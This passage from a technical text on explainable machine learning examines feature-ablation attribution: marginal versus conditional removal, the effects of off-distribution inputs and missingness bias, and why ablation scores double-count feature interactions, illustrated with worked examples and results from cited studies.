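In a linear model, both methods give wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), where E[Xᵢ] is the mean of feature i. Covert and colleagues describe the mean baseline as an approximation to conditional removal that is exact if the features are independent and the model is linear. They add that these assumptions rarely hold for the complex models people want to explain.

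Averaging also helps with features that already equal a fixed baseline. A black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, but it can get a nonzero score under averaging because most of its replacements are brighter. However, positive and negative changes can cancel, and in a linear model a feature at its mean still scores exactly zero. Looking at the K separate changes as well as their average reveals this cancellation.

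### Filling holes in photographs

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) test marginal and conditional removal on image classifiers. Their method, prediction difference analysis, extends earlier work that removed one feature at a time and treated it as independent of the rest. They slide a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the image and replace its contents ten times at each position. For marginal removal, the replacements are patches from the same place in other images. For conditional removal, they sample the window's pixels from a normal distribution, given the pixels around it in a 14 by 14 square. This assumes that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in the image.

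They average the probability of the class over the ten replacements and then compare log-odds:

score = log₂ odds(intact) − log₂ odds(window removed), where odds = p/(1 − p).

If the probability is 0.8 for the intact image and averages 0.5 without the window, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the score is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2. The score depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the logarithm. If the intact probability is 0.99 and two replacements give 0.99 and 0.5, averaging the probabilities first gives a score of 5.1, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.3.

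In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face counted in favour of "cockatoo", while parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think this is probably because the white body supported the network's second-ranked class, "white wolf".

In a comparison of conditional and marginal removal, conditional removal concentrated the scores around the object, while marginal removal also gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. To score highly under conditional removal, a patch has to matter to the class and be hard to guess from its surroundings. The comparison is based on looking at a few maps, though, and a map with scores concentrated around the object isn't necessarily more faithful to the network.

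This averaging took a lot of computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 window positions, so ten replacements at each position take 462,250 runs of the network. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

Generative inpainting models, which learn to fill holes in images, can produce a new object, whereas a normal distribution can continue a patch of sky but not produce an object. Covert and colleagues describe a method, FIDO-CA, that fills the removed region with a sample from such a model. If the inpainting model were perfect, its samples would follow the true conditional distribution, and running the classifier on one filled image would give a one-sample estimate of the conditional average. Covert and colleagues also report that Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainting model to several existing methods, including occlusion, and found improvements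 on many metrics.

Inpainting avoids grey squares, but a good inpainting model will usually fill the hole left by a dog's ear with another ear. The ear then gets little credit, as does the snow behind the husky.

Language models can fill gaps in text in the same way. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, cite earlier work that computes ablation scores with replacements from BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words. In "The film was dreadful and I left early", a model like BERT will mostly fill the gap with other negative words, so "dreadful" will get a low score. Drawing words by their overall frequency would often insert "the" or "of", making the sentence ungrammatical.

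### When one feature reveals another

The two kinds of removal differ most clearly when one feature is a copy of another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, both are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half, and the model uses only x₁, so f = x₁. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the scores are as follows.

| | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
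| Conditional removal | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Marginal removal replaces x₁ with 0 half the time and with 1 the other half, even though x₂ is still 1. The average output is 0.5, so x₁ scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In general, the score of x₁ is x₁ − E[X₁]. x₂ always scores zero because the output doesn't depend on it.

With conditional removal, every replacement for x₁ has to fit x₂ = 1, and the only value that fits is 1. The output doesn't change, so x₁ also scores zero. The prediction seems to depend on neither feature until both are removed together.

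Marginal removal measures how the output depends on the value in an input slot, while conditional removal measures how much a feature adds to the information in the other features. In the earlier table with a person's height in both centimetres and inches, the model uses the centimetres, although they add no information to the inches. Someone debugging the model needs marginal removal, because an error in the centimetres column will change the prediction. Conditional removal is the one to use when deciding which measurements to stop collecting.

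### Should removal respect correlations?

Researchers disagree about which of these counts as removing a feature. Covert and colleagues start from what the output of a classifier means. It estimates the probability of a label Y given all the features, so a version of the model that sees only x_S should estimate the probability of Y given x_S. The laws of probability connect the two:

p(Y | x_S) = Σ p(r | x_S) × p(Y | x_S, r).

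This is conditional removal. Covert and colleagues prove that it is the only way to extend the model to partial inputs that is consistent with a given data distribution. They prove the same for regression models that estimate an average.

Marginal removal can change the average prediction. Suppose the two features are again identical, but f = x₁ × x₂ is the predicted probability of a disease. Half the patients have a prediction of 1 and half have 0, so the average is 1/2. If we remove x₁ from every record using marginal removal, patients with x₂ = 1 get a prediction of 1/2 and the others get 0. The average falls to 1/4, which halves the expected number of sick patients. Under conditional removal, the predictions stay at 1 and 0, so the average stays at 1/2.

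Another argument for conditional removal is that it gives equal scores to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Lin and colleagues show this and suggest that it is a reasonable property to want. Marginal removal lacks this property. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ make the same prediction for every real case, but marginal removal gives all the credit to x₁ in f and to x₂ in g. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, similarly object that baseline and marginal methods emphasise the algebra of the model too much and the statistics of the data too little.

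Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal removal. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Real height and real weight are correlated, but a researcher can enter any height with any weight, and it is the entered numbers that cause the output. Removing a feature is therefore an intervention on the model's input. In the notation of computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S by hand, as opposed to observing that they have those values. Setting some inputs by hand says nothing about the rest, which keep their usual joint distribution. Hence

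E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ p(r) × f(x_S, r),

which is marginal removal. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world, because the only causal claim is that the inputs determine the output.

Their main objection to conditional removal involves Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over subsets of the other features. In the example with f = x₁, observing x₂ = 1 when nothing else is known raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because it reveals that x₁ = 1. Adding x₂ when x₁ is known changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25, although the model doesn't use x₂. Chen and colleagues describe a real mortality model that didn't use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the predictions.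 *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes from such effects that conditional averaging confuses correlation with causation and shouldn't be used when features are correlated.

This objection doesn't apply to the plain ablation score. If f never uses feature i, replacing that feature while keeping the others in place doesn't change the output, wherever the replacement values come from. Conditional ablation has the opposite fault: it can give a score of zero to features that the model does use.

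Janzing and colleagues also compared the methods on linear models, taking wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the true contribution of feature j. Marginal removal had smaller errors on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human movement. But marginal removal is designed to compute exactly this quantity in a linear model, so the experiment can't show which definition is better.

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for finding out which inputs a model uses, and conditional removal for uncovering hidden dependencies. A lender's model might not use an applicant's ethnicity but rely on postcodes that reveal it. Conditional Shapley values would give ethnicity some of the credit, which is useful to someone checking for discrimination. Plain ablation can't do this with either kind of removal, because an input the model doesn't use always scores zero.

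The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The argument from probability is persuasive if the output is meant as a forecast about a population, and the argument from intervention if the aim is to understand the model as a piece of software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice "not a settled matter", and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which version they computed. *Null importance* (2026) treats the effect of changing a feature in the real world as a separate notion and defines a feature as causally irrelevant if no intervention on it would change the distribution of the outcome.

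### Finding plausible replacements

Marginal removal requires only a list of rows from the data, but conditional removal requires knowing which values go together, and the data rarely contain enough matching cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else has exactly that height, so the average might include only the person's own prediction. Accepting anyone within 0.025 feet of that height helps with one feature, but few people are close on twenty features at once.

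Researchers therefore fit a model to supply the missing values. A normal distribution is quick to compute but can be badly wrong if the data have a different shape. A generative model is more flexible but harder to train. Another option is a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce f's outputs when some features are hidden. With a suitable training objective, the best possible surrogate gives the conditional average directly, in a single run. Chen and colleagues consider generative models and surrogates the most promising, but warn that nobody can measure the error on real data because the true conditional averages are unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explores using large pretrained models for tables.

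Estimating conditional distributions is a smaller problem for plain ablation than for Shapley values. Twenty features have over a million subsets, each with its own conditional distribution, but plain ablation needs only twenty of these distributions, one for each feature given the other nineteen.

Even perfect conditional averages can be unstable. Lin and colleagues show that if f changes by at most L per unit of change in its input, so does v(S) with a fixed baseline or marginal removal. With conditional removal the limit rises to L + 2BM, where B bounds the size of the output and M bounds how fast the distribution of the missing features shifts as the remaining ones change. M is zero when the features are independent, but it can be large when one feature is nearly a linear combination of the others, and a small change in the input can then change the score a lot.

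### How much the choice changes the scores

In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) compared removal methods on a model of house prices in King County, Washington. For one 1,360-square-foot house, marginal removal gave floor area a score of −$97,000, while conditional removal gave −$316,000. They also calculated the price of an extra square foot implied by each method, by taking pairs of houses and dividing the difference in their floor-area scores by the difference in their floor areas.

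| How features were removed | Average dollars per square foot |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 95 |
| Mean baseline | 149 |
| Marginal, all training data | 172 |
| Conditional, all training data | 234 |
| Marginal, clustered summary of the training data | 260 |

These are Shapley values, so the gaps for plain ablation could be larger or smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest clustering as a way to cover the data with fewer data points, but surprisingly, the clustered summary in the last row changed the marginal result more than switching to conditional removal did. Conditional removal wasn't slower in this comparison, taking 1.71 seconds per house against 1.83 for marginal removal with all the training data, but knowing whether its replacement values are right is a harder problem than speed.

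Different scores don't necessarily lead to different decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight versions of Shapley values, including fixed baselines and marginal and conditional removal, on five financial and medical risk datasets. Their 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. No version did best on every measure, and none improved the accuracy of the participants' decisions, although seeing explanations made them more confident.

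### How many replacements are enough

If the outputs for different replacements have a standard deviation of σ, the average of K independent draws has a standard error of σ/√K. With σ = 0.2, that is 0.063 for ten draws, 0.02 for 100 and 0.006 for 1,000. Ten draws are enough to detect a score of 0.5. But if two features' scores differ by only 0.01, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 3,200 draws for each feature.

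Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference in their image maps with more than ten samples. Tabular data seems to need more. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They used between 100 and 1,000 randomly chosen patients as replacements and repeated each setting 100 times. They started at 100 because the documentation of SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values, suggests that number. Going from 100 to 1,000 patients cut the variance of the scores by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature, compared with the factor of 10 that the formula predicts.

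The rankings stabilized more slowly. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and measured how closely the exact order within each quarter matched between repetitions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.43 with 100 patients to 0.64 with 1,000. On a looser measure, based only on whether the same features appeared in each quarter, it rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The most and least important features had more stable ranks than those in the middle, perhaps because the middle ones have similar scores. The study covers one dataset and one network, but it suggests that 100 patients are enough to identify the most important features, though not their exact order.

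More draws reduce only the random error. If marginal removal pairs a height of 1.90 metres with a weight of 40 kilograms, a larger sample will contain more such people, and the average will still depend on what the model predicts for them.

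## Ablated inputs unlike the training data

A model trained on real patients has had no examples of people who are 1.90 metres tall and weigh 40 kilograms, so its prediction for such a person is a guess. A photograph with a grey square in it poses the same problem. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour on them as "extrapolation, not interpretation". Ablating a feature can change the output because it removes the feature's information, but also because it makes the input unlike the training data.

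### Two effects in one score

Suppose we knew v*, the output the model should give when it simply lacks feature i. The ablation score would then split into two differences:

aᵢ = [f(x) − v*] + [v* − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)].

The difference f(x) − v* is the information loss, and the rest is the replacement effect.

If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for an intact photograph and 0.5 when a grey square covers the ear, the ear scores 0.4. If v*, the probability after losing only the ear's information, is 0.8, then 0.1 of the score comes from losing the ear and 0.3 comes from the square. If v* is 0.5, the whole score comes from losing the ear. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true. The two effects can also cancel. If v* is 0.6 and the output under the square is 0.9, an information loss of 0.3 and a replacement effect of −0.3 give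 a score of zero.

Trying another baseline changes the replacement effect but not the information loss. If a grey square gives a score of 0.4 and a white square gives 0.2, at least one of the squares is itself affecting the score. If the scores match, the squares may still have an effect, because both may push the output in the same direction. A replacement effect that was equal for every patch would not change the ranking, but the effect can vary with the surroundings. For example, a grey square blends into a grey wall but stands out on grass.

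Running the model more times can describe its response in more detail without solving the problem. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) starts an input and its altered version from the same uninformative state, reveals both step by step, and records the difference between their outputs. If the final difference is large enough to matter, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, all earlier differences count as fragility. In an audit of 72 image classifiers, changing only how the images were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%, with fragility more than quadrupling and evidence barely changing.

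The paper cautions that fragility has several possible causes, including off-distribution inputs, and that the method doesn't distinguish between them. Another problem arises when the altered version is itself an ablated input, because the final difference is then just the ablation score, and a large change in output caused by a grey square would count as evidence.

### What the model never learned

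A trained model may not have a v*. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when a particular model's output changes after a feature is replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs were familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data. Conditional removal offers one candidate for v* that uses the same model, but only if the replacements are plausible.

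Hase and colleagues also object to off-distribution inputs because the resulting scores don't reflect what the model learned from its data, as people expect them to. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then ablates a word by replacing it with a placeholder token. Every ablated input is the same placeholder, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. If one training run gives the placeholder a 0.7 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.2, then "great", at 0.95 in both, scores 0.25 in the first model and 0.75 in the second.

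Lin and colleagues explain that models can agree on every realistic input yet behave differently on ablated ones, so a low importance score doesn't prove that a feature is unused.

With a whole dataset and its correct labels, some of the effects can be separated. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, define the predictive power of a set of features S as the fall in the model's average error when S returns to a fully ablated input. They measure error by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and prove that

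predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

Baseline bias is how far the prediction for a fully ablated input lies from the true class frequencies. Information is how much the model's output helps identify the correct label when only S is intact. Calibration error is the mismatch between the model's confidence and how often it is right, as when it is 90% confident on ablated images but correct on half of them. Only the information term measures how useful the features are. However, calibration is measured over many predictions, so this formula can't split the score of a single prediction.

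### Measuring missingness bias

A replacement effect that pushes many predictions the same way is a missingness bias, a systematic shift caused by the replacement itself and not by the loss of information. The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on clean and on ablated inputs. Let pₖ be the share of clean inputs for which it predicts class k, and qₖ the share of ablated ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second set of shares has moved from the first. It takes the logarithm of the ratio qₖ/pₖ for each class, weights it by qₖ, and adds up the results:

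missingness bias = Σ qₖ × log(qₖ/pₖ).

The result is zero if the shares are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose a model predicts "tumour" for half of all clean scans and "healthy" for the other half. If it predicts "tumour" for 40% of ablated scans and "healthy" for 60%, the bias, using natural logarithms, is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) = −0.089 + 0.109 = 0.02. A split of 26% to 74% gives 0.12, and 10% to 90% gives 0.37.

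The measure uses only the totals, so it misses errors that offset each other. A model that switched every prediction on ablated scans, from "tumour" to "healthy" or vice versa, would keep the 50% split and score zero, the best possible score.

The measure can also penalise a model for predicting correctly from a missing input. If 60% of patients are healthy, the best guess with the whole scan removed is always "healthy". Even an ideal model's share of "healthy" predictions therefore rises from 60% to 100%, and the measure is log(1/0.6) = 0.51. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes would avoid this, because the ideal model would still give "healthy" an average probability of 60%.

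### Crosswords and flatworms

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this bias on ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, but a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set, with a code for each patch's position. Researchers can therefore drop a patch and run the transformer on the rest. Jain and colleagues removed 16-by-16-pixel patches by blacking them out for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and by dropping them for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

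When half of the patches were missing at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S still predicted the classes about equally often. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S predicted a flatworm or a sea slug. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares affected it more than the lost information did.

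The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that switches off random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the outputs. Across eight baseline colours, LIME's top patches for ResNet-50 agreed barely more than random selections would. Removing those patches changed the network's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. For ViT-S, an explanation computed on the network itself worked better than one computed on ResNet-50 or a random one.

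The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so some of the advantage may come from transformers being more robust. Half an image is also unlike the whole images the transformer was trained on. Its predictions stay stable on such inputs, but that doesn't establish that its output equals v*.

Plain ablation removes only one of the 196 patches at a time, so its inputs stay closer to the training data, but the replacement can still distort the scores. One patch usually carries little information, so even a small effect from the replacement itself can make up most of the patch's score. Decker and colleagues also found that ResNet-50's probabilities were least well calibrated when only a small part of the image was missing.

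### Models that accept missing parts

Another remedy is to include ablated inputs in the training data. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable, and its LIME explanations began to outperform random ones.

Hase and colleagues did the same with text classifiers. Each text appeared twice in a training batch under the same label, once complete and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on ablated texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

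The choice of replacement also almost stopped mattering. In classifiers with standard training, replacing tokens with zeros had lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using a placeholder. Averaging over replacements from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, so plausible words don't guarantee good predictions.

Features also tended to look less important in the retrained classifiers. When Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the tokens whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, the drop was smaller in the retrained models on every dataset, by up to 24 points. They argue that strange inputs make it easier to find features that seem decisive, because such inputs can drive the model's confidence to an extreme.

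This training teaches the model to predict the label from whichever features remain. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output approaches the probability of the label given those features, as in conditional removal. Duplicated features therefore score zero here too.

Training a model on inputs with gaps works well if people then use that model. If a team retrains a model just to explain an existing one, the scores describe the new model, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) call "only a surrogate" in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their method, layer masking, lets convolutional networks accept gaps without retraining. The network carries a map of the missing positions from layer to layer. At each layer, it fills a narrow strip along the edge of the gap with averages of neighbouring values, to avoid creating an artificial edge, and ignores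 the rest of the gap. With up to half of the patches missing, ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of images correctly.

However, the shape of a gap can also be informative, as when cutting a dog out along its outline leaves a dog-shaped hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that removing random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most important patches first. Important patches tend to lie together, so removing them leaves one solid hole, while removing random patches leaves scattered black squares that look like a maze.

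### Correcting the output instead

All these remedies change the network or its training. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) instead correct only the network's output. Their main example is a vision transformer that classifies brain scans. It predicts "tumour" for a complete scan, and also when only some of the relevant features remain. But when the researchers black out irrelevant parts, the prediction flips to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, ablation skewed predictions towards "healthy" even when the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, stayed in place.

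Their method, MCal, applies an affine function to the vector of logits z:

R(z) = Wz + c,

where W is a matrix and c a list of constants. With m classes, this takes m² + m numbers, so a model with four classes needs only 20. To find them, the researchers

1. run the model on a clean input and note the class it predicts;
2. ablate random features of the same input and run the model again to get z;
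3. adjust W and c to reduce −log(the corrected probability of the class from step 1), averaged over many such pairs.

Suppose a scan has logits of 3 for "tumour" and 1 for "healthy", and blacking out the background changes them to 1 and 2. Adding 2 to the ablated scan's tumour logit restores the original prediction. Fitting such a correction is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of ablation.

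They tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions, and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) for tabular data. The standard replacements were black patches, a placeholder word and column means. The alternatives were using a different replacement (such as the mean colour for images), retraining on inputs with about half of the features missing, and using a model designed to accept missing parts. The table gives the missingness bias, where lower is better.

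| Dataset | Uncorrected | Other replacement | Retraining | Design that accepts gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA exam questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
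| PhysioNet patient records | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring table | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the other, which consists of brain scans. Changing what replaced the ablated inputs made the bias worse on five of the eight. Models designed to handle missing inputs sometimes did surprisingly badly. For example, XGBoost can handle missing values directly, but using it this way more than doubled the bias on two of the three tabular datasets.

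The comparison with retraining slightly favors MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each level of ablation while a single retrained model had to cover them all. With only one correction for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

The numbers are also low partly because MCal is trained to reproduce the clean predictions, which pulls the class shares back towards their clean values. This training also partly explains why, on brain scans, the top features chosen by LIME and SHAP preserved more of the model's confidence after correction. The training objective rewards keeping the model's original answer when features are missing, so the result isn't independent evidence that the explanations are more accurate.

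### What the corrected scores explain

After correction, the scores describe the original model combined with MCal, but the doctors reading the scans may still be using the original model alone. For plain ablation, the scores with and without correction can be very close. If the correction only adds a constant to each logit and applies equally to intact and ablated inputs, the constant cancels in the subtraction and the logit scores don't change. If it applies only to ablated inputs, every score shifts by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but can turn positive scores negative. A full matrix W can also change the ranking, because it mixes in the logits of other classes.

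The correction probably matters more for LIME and Shapley values, which remove many features at once, than for methods that remove one feature at a time. An image missing one of its 196 patches is closer to a complete image than to one missing a tenth of its patches, so it would get the correction fitted to complete images.

MCal can also hide a real loss of evidence. Imagine 100 ablated scans with identical logits, for which the original model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.3. In 80 of them, the tumour is still visible but the black patches have distorted the model's output. In another 15, the patches cover the tumour. The model had classified the remaining five as healthy before ablation. Because it predicted "tumour" for 95 of the 100 clean scans, the correction that best fits this group gives all 100 ablated scans a probability of 0.95, including the 15 in which the tumour is covered.

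This corrects the error for the 80 scans with visible tumours but removes a real effect for the 15 with hidden tumours. If the intact scans also had a probability of 0.95, the score for covering the tumour falls from 0.65 to 0. MCal can't treat the two groups differently because it receives only the logits, which are the same for both.

This limitation also prevents MCal from adding evidence that isn't in the logits. If ablation removed everything that distinguishes the patients, all their logits would be identical, and the best correction would assign each class a probability equal to its overall share of the clean predictions. The corrected output is best understood as an estimate, based on the ablated input's logits, of what the model would have predicted on the complete input. This estimate is useful when the black patches have mainly shifted the logits, but misleading when the original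 model depended on the missing part.

Sridhar and colleagues observe that, after correction, LIME tends to give less importance to the borders of brain scans, and that relevant features are less likely to occur there. But if the original model relied on a hospital's label at the border, the lower score would hide that reliance.

Decker and colleagues take a more cautious approach because they worry that arbitrary corrections could distort the behaviour they are trying to explain. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by one number, which depends on how much of the input is missing. This changes the model's confidence but never the order of the classes, so if ablation wrongly changes a prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", ReCalX can't change it back. With a zero baseline, it cut ResNet-50's largest calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. It also made plain ablation scores more stable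 under small changes to the image, on average, for all four networks tested.

A direct test of MCal would be to black out the whole tumour in scans where doctors have marked it. If no other signs of disease remain, the corrected model should become much less confident that the scan shows a tumour. If its confidence stays high, the correction is restoring the original answer without the evidence for it.

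## Why the scores do not add up to the change in output

Ablation scores can be hard to interpret even when every replacement is harmless. Suppose a model rates how much a photograph looks like a study room by the formula

f = 3 × book + 2 × book × desk × lamp,

where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. A picture with all three objects gets a rating of 5 and a picture with none gets 0, so the total change is 5. Removing the book lowers the rating to 0, and removing the desk or the lamp lowers it to 3. The scores are therefore 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.

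The excess of 4 comes from the 2 points that the formula adds when all three objects are present. Removing any one object loses those points, so all three scores include them, and the sum counts them three times instead of once. Off-distribution inputs do not contribute to the excess, because the formula gives a sensible rating for every combination of objects.

### Splitting the output among sets of features

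We can make this precise by splitting the output into parts that each belong to one set of features. As before, v(S) is the output when only the features in S keep their original values. With no features in place, the output is f(b), so J(∅) = v(∅) = f(b). The part that belongs to a single feature is what it adds to the baseline on its own:

J({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅).

A pair's part is whatever remains of v({i, j}) after subtracting all the smaller parts:

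J({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − J({i}) − J({j}) − J(∅) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

Larger sets work the same way: J(S) is v(S) minus the parts of all the smaller subsets of S. In terms of the outputs alone, the signs alternate:

J(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself,

where |S| is the number of features in S. Mathematicians call this pattern inclusion–exclusion, and game theorists call J(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, point out that the rule works in both directions. Defining J this way is equivalent to requiring that

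v(S) = Σ J(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The output is always the sum of the parts whose members are all present. In the study-room example, v(book) = 3, so J(book) = 3. Adding only a desk leaves the output at 3, so J(book, desk) = 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 0. For all three objects, J = 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 2. The other parts are zero. "Interaction" is a poor name for a single feature's part, and Deng and colleagues call J({i}) the feature's independent effect.

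### The size of the gap

The rest is subtraction. With every feature in place, the output is

v(N) = the sum of J(S) over all sets S.

Ablating feature i removes every part that needs it, so

v(N without i) = the sum of J(S) over all sets S that do not contain i.

The difference between these two lines is the ablation score:

aᵢ = the sum of J(S) over all sets S that contain i.

Ablating everything leaves only J(∅), so

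f(x) − f(b) = the sum of J(S) over all non-empty sets S.

Now add up the scores of all features. The interaction J(S) appears in the score of each of its |S| members, so the sum contains it |S| times, while the total change contains it once. Hence

sum of the scores − total change = Σ (|S| − 1) × J(S), over all non-empty sets S.

Single features add nothing to the gap because |S| − 1 = 0. A pair adds its interaction once, a set of three adds its interaction twice, and so on. In the study room example, the gap is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4.

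Deng and colleagues proved the central step, that ablation gives each interaction in full to every member. Their proof expands the model as a Taylor series around the baseline, so it requires a smooth function. The subtraction above uses only the outputs v(S), so it also covers decision trees and networks whose outputs have sharp corners. Deng and colleagues also tested their theorem on a small network for handwritten digits, where the first- and second-order Taylor terms alone reproduced the ablation scores with an average error of 2.46%. Their baselines were the original images plus random noise, and a short series works best when the input and the baseline are close together.

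Measuring the gap is easy, because it takes only one run of the model beyond those for the scores, on the baseline itself. Finding out which features cause the gap is harder, because n features have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. Ren and colleagues report that most of these sets have an interaction close to zero in trained networks, and that usually fewer than 100 are large enough to matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A cheaper check is to ablate two features together and compute

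aᵢ + aⱼ − (the score of i and j as a group) = the sum of J(S) over all sets S that contain both.

This takes one extra run per pair, or 190 runs for all the pairs among twenty features.

### Conjunction, redundancy and products

The gap can be positive or negative, and it depends on the baseline.

| Model and input | Baseline | Scores | Sum of scores | Total change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
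| 3 × book + 2 × book × desk × lamp at (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 5, 2, 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁ × x₂ at (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 6, 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| x₁ × x₂ at (3, 2) | (1, 1) | 4, 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The study room is a conjunction, in which several features must be present together. The second model shows the opposite case, redundancy, in which either feature is enough. It uses ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With both features at 0, the output is 1 − 1 = 0. With either or both at 1, the output is 1. When both are present, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero, although removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature has an independent effect of 1, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the independent effect in each score.

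*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this small network to show how ablation can underestimate features whose contribution has saturated. The gradient underestimates them here too, because the slopes at (1, 1) are zero.

With the zero baseline, replacing either feature in the product reduces the output from 6 to 0, so each feature appears responsible for all of it. With the baseline (1, 1), each feature also has an effect when the other stays at its baseline value, so less of the change is joint. The joint effect in this model is J({1, 2}) = (x₁ − b₁) × (x₂ − b₂), which is 3 × 2 = 6 for the zero baseline and 2 × 1 = 2 for (1, 1).

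Averaging over many replacement values doesn't make the scores add up to the change in output. The derivation holds for any way of computing v(S), including marginal and conditional removal. If each replacement serves as a baseline in turn, each feature's averaged score still includes the full average of every interaction the feature takes part in.

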